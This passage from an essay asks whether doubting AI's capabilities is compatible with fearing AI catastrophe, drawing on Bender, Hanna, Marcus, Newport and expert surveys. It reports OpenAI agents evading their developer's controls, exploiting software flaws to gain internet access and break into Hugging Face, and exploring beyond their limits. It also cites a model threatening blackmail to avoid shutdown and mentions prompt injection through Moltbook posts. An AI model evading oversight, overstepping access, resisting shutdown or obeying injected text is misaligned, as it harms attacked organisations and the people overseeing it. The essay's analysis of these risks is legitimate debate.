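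The negligence reading doesn't make the risk small, which is the important point for the one-package claim. Klonick, Khlaaf and Salvaggio all reject the story of an unstoppable machine. Klonick thinks the evidence shows "ordinary firms that cut corners", yet concedes that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication. Salvaggio says the agents' behavior is still worth worrying about. OpenAI had money, security experts and about six weeks of warning signs, but still failed to stop its agents from attacking another company. If the cause was ordinary carelessness, other companies will probably make similar mistakes, and many will have fewer experts to notice.

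The break-in also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI has to earn its authority, though in a different way from the PocketOS accident. OpenAI had decided not to give its agents internet access, but they got it anyway. Limiting an agent's permissions is still sensible, but it offers less protection once the agent can find flaws in the software that enforces the limits.

### How far the damage was from a catastrophe

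The harm in July was small. According to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier reproduces, the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers, but the only customer content the attackers reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. OpenAI says the attackers also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models its users download. None of the accounts mentions an injury.

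OpenAI's agents appear to have evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, two of the kinds of behavior listed in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. But the harm was far below the law's thresholds.

The break-in is also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack software, removed the usual filters, given many of them impossible tasks and let some run for days. An agent that books flights or edits spreadsheets rarely works under such conditions, and the hundredfold difference OpenAI measured suggests that the conditions matter a great deal.

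The harm was small partly because the agents were looking for information and had no reason to destroy anything. One obtained a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. It declined to do either on ethical grounds, but kept exploring. Agents can also do damage unintentionally, as when their traffic crashed OpenAI's package server. But the July events don't show how likely agents are to reach equipment that can kill people.

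## How do critics who equate doom with boosterism treat misuse and accidents?

After OpenAI announced in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to the aftermath. They criticized Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for claiming that the singularity, the moment when AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow, had already arrived. In September, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommended Eryk Salvaggio's article on the break-in to readers anxious about AI in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They wrote that the article dispels the idea that the models "escaped containment". That may reassure someone who feared that a machine had become conscious, but it does little for a company that other agents might attack next.

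### The coin and its two sides

In the same newsletter, Bender and colleagues quote a passage from *The AI Con* that describes "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of one coin. According to the passage, both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. Bender said in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that both groups think AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and that they disagree only about whether it will kill everyone or solve everyone's problems.

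Equating doom with boosterism is fair in the case of an executive who warns of disaster while racing to build the technology. It fits ControlAI much less well, because the group campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, which would be odd if it thought superintelligence was inevitable. Bender and Hanna reject alignment research partly because they think it presupposes that AI is inevitable. *"The AI Con" Con*, a blog review of their book, replies that people can plan for bioweapons without believing that anyone is bound to develop them.

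Hanna also told KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people, citing *AI 2027*'s lead author, who she said works at OpenAI. The two groups do overlap, but that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a poor example. He had left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly.

A bigger problem with treating doom and boosterism as one package is that the assumption they share, that AI will become extremely capable, is needed for the takeover argument but not for the arguments from misuse and accidents. A criminal who misuses a model supplies the aim, so the model doesn't even have to be autonomous.

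Bender had taken a similar line in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, published a statement in reply. They said the letter focused on imaginary digital minds when the real harm came from people and companies using automated systems now. They pointed to exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, and they wanted regulators to force companies to be transparent and accountable. These critics have never held that AI is harmless, but their views on large-scale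 misuse and accidents are harder to establish because their responses have varied.

### Denying that the harm could be large

These critics most flatly deny the risks of takeover and extinction. In the book, they call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin" and perhaps nonexistent, and Bender and colleagues repeat this in the newsletter. In the May 2026 podcast *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) responded to a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. One speaker, the AI researcher David Krueger, said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years. Bender joked that she would be surprised too, because she thinks it will never happen.

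In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna also attack "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Estimates at a Senate forum in late 2023 ranged from 0 to 90%, and Bender and Hanna conclude that such numbers come from fantasy, not data. They are right that nobody has measured this probability, but a range that wide is a sign of ignorance, and ignorance doesn't justify settling on 0% any more than on 90%.

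These critics come closest to denying a danger from misuse in an undated episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 about Google's tests of its Gemini models for "dangerous capabilities". Google tested for hacking ability, among other things, and found no strong dangerous capabilities. The episode's introduction calls the exercise "the same nonsense" because it ignores the real problems of badly developed and badly deployed models. Dismissing such tests did little harm when models were poor at hacking. But by December 2026, similar tests had shown models breaking into a well-defended simulated network, and criminals were using AI to attack real ones. Someone who still dismissed tests of hacking ability would have missed the warning.

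A second example comes from the Sanders panel, where Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described an experiment in which a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and threatened to reveal his affair. Bender replied that Anthropic had done "some interactive fiction" with its model Claude, and that the output roughly matched Tegmark's story. Bender is partly right. Anthropic had invented the company and its emails, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would behave like this in an ordinary office. But the same words would threaten a real person if somebody had connected the model to a real email account.

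Bender supplied that missing connection herself earlier in the episode, when she described agents as machines for extruding synthetic text that people have hooked up to other software, so that they take "random actions" in the world. Taken literally, her description is a reason to expect accidents if agents run something like a water plant.

However, the word "random" is misleading when applied to misuse. Suppose breaking into a server takes ten correct commands in a row, and a random guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right each time. The chance of success is then one in a hundred billion billion. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face within days of reaching the internet, so their actions can't have been random in that sense. Bender may mean only that the software has no intentions of its own, which could be true without making an attack any less effective.

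### Accepting the harm under another name

The opening chapter of *The AI Con* describes what most people would call a catastrophe. The Israeli army used a system called the Gospel, marketed as AI, to choose targets in Gaza, in a war that killed tens of thousands of civilians in its first three months. Bender and Hanna write that the system was "far from the only ingredient", but they argue that it let the army choose targets much faster and helped it justify them. The targets included residential high-rises where a single member of Hamas might live.

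Bender and Hanna describe the Gospel, the Israeli military's AI targeting system, as a present harm, alongside the cases of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two Black residents of Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition errors. The scale is very different. If the Gospel was responsible for only 1% of 20,000 deaths, that would be 200 people, four times the threshold of 50 in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law covers only frontier models and single incidents. Bender and Hanna therefore already accept that fairly ordinary software can contribute to mass killing, though they don't call it doom.

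These critics treat accidents much as they treat misuse. In June 2026, the newsletter of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered Seattle's use of AI to process emergency calls and asked whether a language model would decide who needs an ambulance. The show notes for a November episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), call AI safety advocates "grifters" and list a joke about AI "screwing up air traffic control" among short items on smart glasses and a book vending machine. A serious air traffic failure could kill several hundred people at once, and many AI safety advocates would be glad to discuss that risk.

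Hanna's main complaint about Krueger in the Sanders episode was that he displaced accountability. Krueger talked about companies building autonomous systems, but not about the critical systems these are connected to or the officials and managers who connect them. Gary Marcus makes almost the same point about AI's access to critical systems, but he treats it as a reason to fear mediocre AI, while Hanna uses it to dismiss the panel.

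Their view of how companies adopt AI makes the dismissal harder to defend. Hanna and Bender told KQED that fear of missing out drives adoption, and that managers who believe the hype pressure their staff to use AI tools. A manager who believes a sales pitch can replace a good worker with a bad tool, so their view is consistent, though *"The AI Con" Con* says it is contradictory because useless software could not replace writers. A hospital manager could make the same mistake. People who think that AI is unreliable and that hype makes organizations buy it anyway have more reason to expect accidents than people who think AI works well. On this point, Bender and Hanna should be more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organizations to be cautious.

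### Leaving it out

Critics who equate doom with boosterism often don't discuss misuse or accidents. *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with Bender and Hanna about their book, covers labor, public services, scientific publishing and the climate, but does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or accidents with many deaths. One interview is weak evidence, since the interviewer chose most of the topics and AI was much worse at hacking in mid-2025.

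The newsletter's treatment of Moltbook is a better example. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, and some excited observers thought the agents were plotting against their owners. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype*, showed why this was silly. The site claimed more than 1.5 million agents, but one person could register many of them, and people could post while posing as agents. Language models trained on a lot of Reddit posts will also produce text that resembles them.

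While debunking this, they mention that agents get access to the user's command line and can start other programs from it, but they do not discuss what might go wrong. Yet anyone could post instructions on Moltbook, and an agent that followed them might delete its owner's files or hand over passwords without plotting anything. In the newsletter, they do direct readers to an earlier podcast episode with Margaret Mitchell about what people should really worry about with agents, so they had not ignored the subject altogether.

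Bender's advice may help explain the silence about misuse. She told Hendrix that people should ask what a system automates, whether its output can sensibly follow from its input, how its makers built and tested it, who might be harmed and what those people could do about it. If nobody can answer, that is a strong reason to refuse the system. These are excellent questions for a hospital or a school, and asking them more widely would probably prevent accidents. But they do not stop criminals, who use a system without their victims' permission and do not care whether it was properly tested.

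### Does the new label change anything?

Suppose a city uses AI to sort emergency calls, and each year there is a 1% chance of a failure that kills 100 people. The expected toll is one death a year, whether people call the failure an AI accident or negligence by the city. If calling it negligence leads voters to demand enough human dispatchers to take over when the software fails, the chance might drop to 0.1% and the expected toll to one death every ten years. If it only changes whom newspapers blame afterwards, the expected toll stays the same.

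The label therefore matters because it suggests a remedy. Blaming the machine encourages people to study it, and perhaps to leave that work to the company that made it. Blaming the company or the buyer suggests inspections, lawsuits, strikes and refusal to buy. These remedies may well be more useful for accidents, because somebody decided to install the system. They are less useful against an anonymous attacker who has downloaded a free model, although a court might still ask whether the model's developer took reasonable care.

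Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher who joined Bender and Hanna for the Sanders episode, compared AI with nuclear weapons. Maréchal said that people who discuss nuclear weapons never imagine that the bombs have agency, because humans obviously build them and decide how to use them. This is a good objection to talk of AI as an alien species. But human responsibility for a catastrophe doesn't make it less serious, and hardly anyone concludes that nuclear war is a small risk because bombs have no will of their own.

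Bender also doubted that governments could control AI by treaty as they did nuclear weapons, because they would be making promises about what private companies do. Governments have made such promises before under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires member countries to regulate their own chemical industries and admit inspectors to private plants. The role of private companies therefore doesn't rule out an AI treaty, though one would face many other obstacles, such as how to inspect software.

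### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) a "ruse" that distracts people from the daily harm that companies do with AI. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies want people to look at supposed threats to humanity and ignore environmental destruction and exploited workers.

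The argument spread in September, when Sanders and AI whistleblowers were warning of grave danger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI war machines. Richard Seymour made a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The next day the same magazine published Leigh Phillips's reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which rejects the idea that alarm about AI merely exaggerates its power for the benefit of big technology companies. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. All four writers were addressing the political left, so the dispute is not simply between industry and its critics.

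The charge that talk of doom is a distraction combines a claim about companies' motives with a claim about effects. A company might hope to distract people and fail, or distract them without meaning to. Outsiders can rarely prove what a company intended, but researchers can test whether such talk distracts people.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various harms. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.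 Participants were generally much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But reading a few headlines in a survey is only weakly comparable to years of news coverage. Survey participants can also worry about every risk at once, whereas senators have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether warnings about extinction divert that time and money from present harms.

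Bender and Hanna's examples are mixed on this. In the Sanders episode, Bender noted that one of the nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 was entirely about doom. She may object to even one, but other forums covered work, elections and privacy. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in passing during the panel. But Maréchal had recently attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders, and praised it as being about labor apart from a few doomer phrases. Sanders appears to have added one worry to another, much as the participants in the experiments did.

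Even if talk of catastrophic AI risk did distract from present harms, that alone would not show that people should stop it. The philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Its conclusion requires assuming that the two subjects compete for attention and that present harms deserve more of it. Whether they do depends partly on how large the catastrophic risk is, which is the point in dispute.

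The competition between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe is also weakest for the kinds of catastrophe that Bender and Hanna discuss least. A hospital that improves its computer security protects patients against today's ransomware and a much larger attack. A city that keeps its human dispatchers protects the next caller and the thousand who might call during a software failure. Research on controlling a superintelligence would help today's patients and callers less, so the complaint that it distracts from present harms is more reasonable.

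### The charge of denialism

Some opponents think these critics have simply not noticed how good AI has become. *"The AI Con" Con*, a review of Bender and Hanna's book, says the book would have been accurate enough about the AI of 2020, and points out that the two admit to not using the technology they discuss. According to the review, they call ChatGPT souped-up autocomplete and ignore reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and not just for predicting text. An essay in The Philosophical Salon calls the belief that language models do not work "denialism" and traces it to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and *The AI Con*. It concludes that the belief may have had some logic two years earlier but has become untenable.

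Bender and Hanna finished the book in late 2024, so it could not have covered the proofs and break-ins of 2026. Their more recent comments are harder to excuse. In the May podcast, Krueger said that the leading companies use AI to write nearly all their code and are trying to automate their research. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked for the evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's internal records has since provided some.

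Hanna had a better argument about tests. The best model solved 2% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench in late 2023, while Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%. Hanna replied that success on such a test does not show that a model can do the job the test is supposed to represent, and Bender added that the answers may have been in the training data. Both objections are sound, and the gap Naam found between benchmarks and companies' internal work supports the first. But leaked answers cannot explain the proof of VP ≠ VNP, and the flaws agents used against Hugging Face were in real software.

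Bender answered such charges in January 2026 in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, a post in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter. She described what she saw as a new tactic by AI boosters to erase the work of people resisting the project of "AI". Her title fairly distinguishes opposing a technology from denying that it works. A person can know that a facial recognition system works and still not want the police to have it. Much of what Bender and Hanna want, such as union contracts that limit AI at work, does not depend on AI being bad at anything.

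Even with this distinction, evidence can count against their claims about the technology. In a passage the reviewer quotes, for example, they write that what is currently being developed as AI "does not work" for most of the world's people, and offer this as a reason to reject the idea of alignment. If they underestimate AI, they will also underestimate how much it helps an attacker, though their fear of unreliable systems in hospitals and police stations can still be reasonable.

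### How much of their view is defensible?

The strongest version of their view is that companies' warnings about their own products are not evidence, and that AI systems are products people build, sell and connect to other things, so people can refuse them and be held accountable for the results. This refutes the takeover story as executives and films often tell it, in which a machine is bound to wake up and decide to kill everyone, but not the more careful version by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or inevitable. It requires companies to succeed at something they are openly trying to do, and Bender's confidence that this will never happen is a forecast that needs its own evidence.

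On accidents, the same view supports concern about catastrophic risk more than it undermines it. If people connect unreliable software to critical systems because they believe the hype, debunking the hype is a safety measure, and failing to debunk it could lead to many deaths.

Bender and Hanna treat doom and boosterism as one package. To extend that claim to misuse, they would have to show that AI gives attackers little useful help. For biology, they could cite the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, though newer models may help more than those tested. For hacking, the AI-assisted attacks of 2026 are evidence against this.

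## Do capability skeptics who want strong regulation disprove the one-package claim?

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Cal Newport are about as scornful of AI companies' promises as Bender and Hanna are, and both want governments to regulate the companies strictly. They seem to disprove the one-package claim by rejecting the hype without dismissing the danger, but whether they do depends on what each of them fears and how one reads the claim.

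### A claim about logic or a claim about people

Read logically, the one-package claim means that nobody can consistently reject the inflated view of AI's power and still expect a catastrophe, because the expectation depends on that view. A single person who does both consistently would refute the claim.

Finding someone who doubts AI's power and fears an AI catastrophe does not show that the two beliefs are compatible, because people often hold contradictory beliefs. A clear counterexample is someone who rejects the hype, thinks there is a real risk of mass deaths or comparable damage, and has reasons for thinking so that still hold if AI is as limited as they say. Wanting regulation is not enough, because governments also regulate businesses they don't expect to cause a catastrophe, such as restaurants and hairdressers.

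Read statistically, the claim is that people who doubt AI's power usually doubt its dangers too. The examples of Marcus and Newport can't refute that, just as one smoker who lives to 95 doesn't refute the link between smoking and early death. Testing it would require surveying the same people about AI's power and its dangers. But the statistical reading is much less useful to a critic of AI doom claims, because only the logical reading would let someone dismiss a warning without examining it.

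### Marcus from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the same month as the essay on "mediocre AI", Marcus signed the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. About two months later, he did not join the business leaders and researchers who signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Taipei Times reported in June that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete.

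Marcus did offer a fairly concrete scenario for a smaller disaster. People use AI to manipulate financial markets, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates, possibly to nuclear war. This requires little of AI, which only has to cause some confusion before angry and mistaken governments escalate the dispute. But many things would have to go wrong in a row, and Marcus did not say how likely that was. He also feared that convincing fakes would decide elections, and he wanted "serious regulation".

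By the summer of 2025, Marcus was mainly arguing against the forecast that human-level AI would arrive within two or three years. He later listed things that language models still did badly, such as telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. He pointed out that a $55 Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, could beat them at chess. He could hardly find any field in which they truly acted without human intervention. He also wrote that discussing the risks from AGI would become relevant only if AI could outcompete human scientists and engineers, and he saw no sign of that outside menial work.

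Parts of this list are outdated. Within about a year, AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked for days without supervision. By Marcus's test, the discussion of AGI risk is now relevant at least in mathematics.

That autumn Marcus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, which Max Tegmark had called the most important book of the decade and the New York Times had likened to Scientology. His review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, placed the truth somewhere between the two and advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In December, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he said that language models are not AGI but give people a chance to think about a world that has it. He thought the rehearsal was going poorly, because a model may make things up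 or harm someone even when its developers tell it not to.

In 2023 he had called language models an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. Both metaphors imply that language models are not AGI, but a dress rehearsal also implies that AGI is coming. In the early 2026 essay that blamed doomers for feeding the hype, he wrote that he was not a doomer himself, but that society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time.

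Marcus made his largest concession in August 2026, in an interview with Brangham and Norris about the Hugging Face break-in, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. He said it was clear that AI systems were "getting stronger and more powerful", which he attributed to loops that make a system try again until it gets something right, but he insisted that the systems were "not actually that smart". He argued that they can't be relied on to understand an instruction not to steal passwords, so the risk grows as more of them hack. He called for binding industry standards and criminal liability.

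Since then Marcus has continued to treat AI as both overrated and dangerous. On October 22, he reported that AI agents were attacking American banks and wondered which piece of infrastructure might be next. Two weeks later he wrote that the generative AI bubble might finally have popped. These claims are compatible, because a company's shares can be overpriced while its product, or a cheap copy of it, is good enough to rob a bank.

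### Newport's case for intervention

Newport used to treat AI companies' warnings mainly as publicity. The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes a June New York Times essay in which he mocked a "scary-sounding" Anthropic report about AI that might one day design its own successor.

His tone changed in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

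Newport's angry reply, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, tries to identify which systems could be dangerous. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that keeps asking a language model what to do next and carries out each suggestion. Millions of programmers use such agents every day without alarming results. The ones that worry him also have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few or no checks on the commands they run, and permission to keep trying for days unsupervised. He had earlier compared giving such agents hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building the worrying kind and lose almost no expected revenue.

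A day later, in the post where he calls superintelligence a fairy tale, Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that many technical innovations would have to come first. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and thought even the mayhem was entirely avoidable. But he had stopped believing the companies would reform themselves, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. So he called for intervention and suggested that Congress might act.

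His list of four features describes the July break-in well, and OpenAI's later tests, which used the same set-up as its customers, support it. The list works less well as a guide to all the harm agents do. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was an ordinary coding agent. The criminals who use Artex want an unsupervised agent with hacking tools, and many attackers run cheap open models that rules for Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't cover. One of Newport's readers pointed out that a Meta model had also broken out of its test, so the problem can't just be the odd beliefs of two companies.

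Newport's argument is weaker when he dismisses the idea that AI could build better AI as a trope from the 1960s, since an old idea can still be right. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already helps to develop its successors, though they are far from showing that the process ends in superintelligence.

### Which of them is a clean counterexample?

Newport does not disprove the one-package claim, at least going by his own words, because he denies that the risk is catastrophic. His view on extinction even fits the claim, since he rejects superintelligence and therefore the fear of extinction too.

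But Newport seems to use "catastrophic" for something close to the end of humanity. If an unsupervised agent did as much damage as NotPetya, the result would be mayhem in his terms and could be a catastrophe under California's law. He also writes that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". Since he never says how much harm he means, counting him as a counterexample would be unfair.

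One of his readers is a better candidate. She or he argues in a comment on the second post that swarms of agents could cause immense harm without superintelligence, by exploiting small defects in banking and communications systems faster than people can fix them.

Marcus has two worries, and only one makes him a clear counterexample to the one-package claim. He fears that unreliable AI could help start or escalate a war that kills thousands or millions of people. This fear is consistent with assuming that AI has modest capabilities, because it is about unreliability. He would have less reason to fear the systems in that role if they became dependable.

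Marcus's other worry is that AGI will arrive in a decade or two and nobody will know how to align it. This worry requires powerful AI, so it fails under the modest capability assumption. It still counts against a version of the one-package claim in which "hype" means short timelines, since Marcus rejects short timelines and worries anyway. A critic who regards any belief in AGI as hype could fairly reply that Marcus partly accepts the hype on this point. His demands for regulation don't separate the two worries, since rules about monitoring agents mostly address present systems, while better alignment methods would matter most for later ones.

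Marcus's August concession doesn't undermine the example, even though he sounds more alarmed now that AI is stronger. Capability matters to some extent, since an agent that cannot hack is no threat to a bank. But it isn't hype to say that agents broke into Hugging Face, and accepting it doesn't commit Marcus to anyone's forecast for 2030.

Other skeptics come close to Marcus's position. Sublime (2025) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI and that the threat comes from current models' limitations, uses and lack of regulation. A threat need not be a catastrophe, though, so Marcus's fear of a war is the clearer example of a skeptic worried about catastrophic risk.

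That fear refutes the logical reading even if the war is very unlikely, because a counterexample only has to be consistent. For the same reason, the refutation proves little about how worried anyone should be. It does show that a skeptic has to assess the arguments about war, biology and cyberattack one by one, and can't dismiss them all on the grounds that AI is overrated.

### Do these skeptics borrow their alarm from the hype?

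A defender of the one-package claim could reply that such skeptics are inconsistent because they dismiss claims about AI's power as hype, then use the same claims when they want to frighten the public.

Newport's headline is open to this charge because it says that Anthropic has threatened to kill billions of people, while he argues in the essay that Anthropic has no way to build the machine that would do it. But his argument doesn't depend on the threat being real. In the same way, police have good reason to stop a man who speeds through a town because he thinks ghosts are chasing him, even if they don't believe in ghosts.

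We can test whether a skeptic's alarm depends on hype by removing everything the skeptic considers hype and seeing how much alarm is left. Newport would still worry about careless companies and agents with hacking tools. Marcus would still worry about convincing fakes and unreliable military software, and also about AGI, since he has only ever denied that it is close.

The charge is fairer as a criticism of how skeptics use evidence. Newport calls the agents in the July attack a "relatively common technology" and blames the way OpenAI set them up. But those agents found unknown flaws in two companies' software, which earlier chatbots could not have done however they were set up. Someone who cites the agents' success as a reason for alarm should also count it as evidence of their ability. Marcus did so in August, but Newport mostly hasn't. If he did, he would probably worry more about misuse.

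### Do the two doubts go together among AI experts?

The largest relevant survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers. For its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them in universities and about a fifth students. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

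Yet most respondents still favored some control over AI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the pursuit of AGI, and 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned. If the same people answered the questions about scaling and about risks and benefits, at least 53% must have given both answers, because 76% and 77% add up to 153%. However, 70% opposed the more drastic step of halting AGI research until it is fully safe.

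These figures show that people who doubt scaling often want caution, but they give little information about views on catastrophe. About 61% of those who answered AAAI's questions on ethics and safety named regulation as a key strategy, but the most common concerns were misinformation (75%) and privacy (59%). Survey respondents could choose their topics, and the percentages suggest that only about 160 answered this part.

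A person can also doubt that scaling will work without doubting AGI. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety and has warned of extinction from AI, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him. The survey predates the mathematical proofs of 2026, so researchers might answer differently now.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked the same people about AI capabilities and catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce it, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

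In the survey, 73% did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so at least 50% must belong to both groups, assuming that the same people answered both questions. Some of the 73% were undecided about AGI, so not all of them are skeptics. For a stricter comparison, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 19% of the sample, or about 21 people, must have agreed with that and still wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks.

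Being concerned about a risk is compatible with thinking it small, and 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The averages for different professions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), give the statistical reading some support:

| Statement in Field's survey | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
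| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

In Field's study, safety researchers believed most in AGI and worried most about catastrophe. But there were only about ten of them, most came from the fellowship program in which Field did the study, and people who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers. The pattern was weaker among the other participants. Academics were more likely than people in industry to think AGI too far away to worry about, but less likely to call the risks overstated.

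Field writes that the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about is highly correlated with other beliefs. Some of that correlation comes from the wording, because the statement combines a forecast with a judgment about whether to worry. Anyone who is worried has to disagree with it, even if they expect AGI in 2090.

The strongest correlations in the survey concern control. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that its users could always switch it off and that the risks were overstated. The statement about whether existing methods can produce AGI is not part of this group. The experts therefore seem to disagree about danger mainly because they disagree about whether AI will stay under control, and less because of their views on how capable current methods can become.

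Field suggests that many skeptics are simply unfamiliar with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation. The worry could also come before the familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about safety.

One respondent combined the beliefs much as Marcus does. They thought neural networks could never produce AGI, but that people could certainly use AI where it doesn't belong, for instance to control a vehicle directly.

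### Forecasters who expected powerful AI but not doom

An older study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked at the connection from the opposite direction. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptical of the risk. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another.

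The participants hardly changed their minds. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Yet the two groups almost agreed about capability. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%.

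If a catastrophe requires AI of this kind, the skeptics' figures imply a risk of about 0.13% once it exists, and the concerned group's figures imply about 23%. These numbers are rough because they combine medians from different questions. Still, doubt about whether such AI will arrive explains almost none of the gap. The skeptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, that AI was less likely to develop dangerous goals, and that society would respond in time.

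Capability did matter in another way, because the groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans at everything. The median concerned participant expected that by 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Their forecasts of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. So these skeptics differed partly in expecting the danger to come later, much as Marcus expects AGI to come later.

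Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. One candidate was AI solving novel mathematical problems, which it has since done. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would leave the two sides very slightly further apart. The skeptics said they would respond more to actual harm. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%.

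Some skeptics also thought their own low forecasts justified action. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone can therefore think the danger is unlikely and still want strong rules to address it, which is another reason not to infer a person's forecast from their politics.

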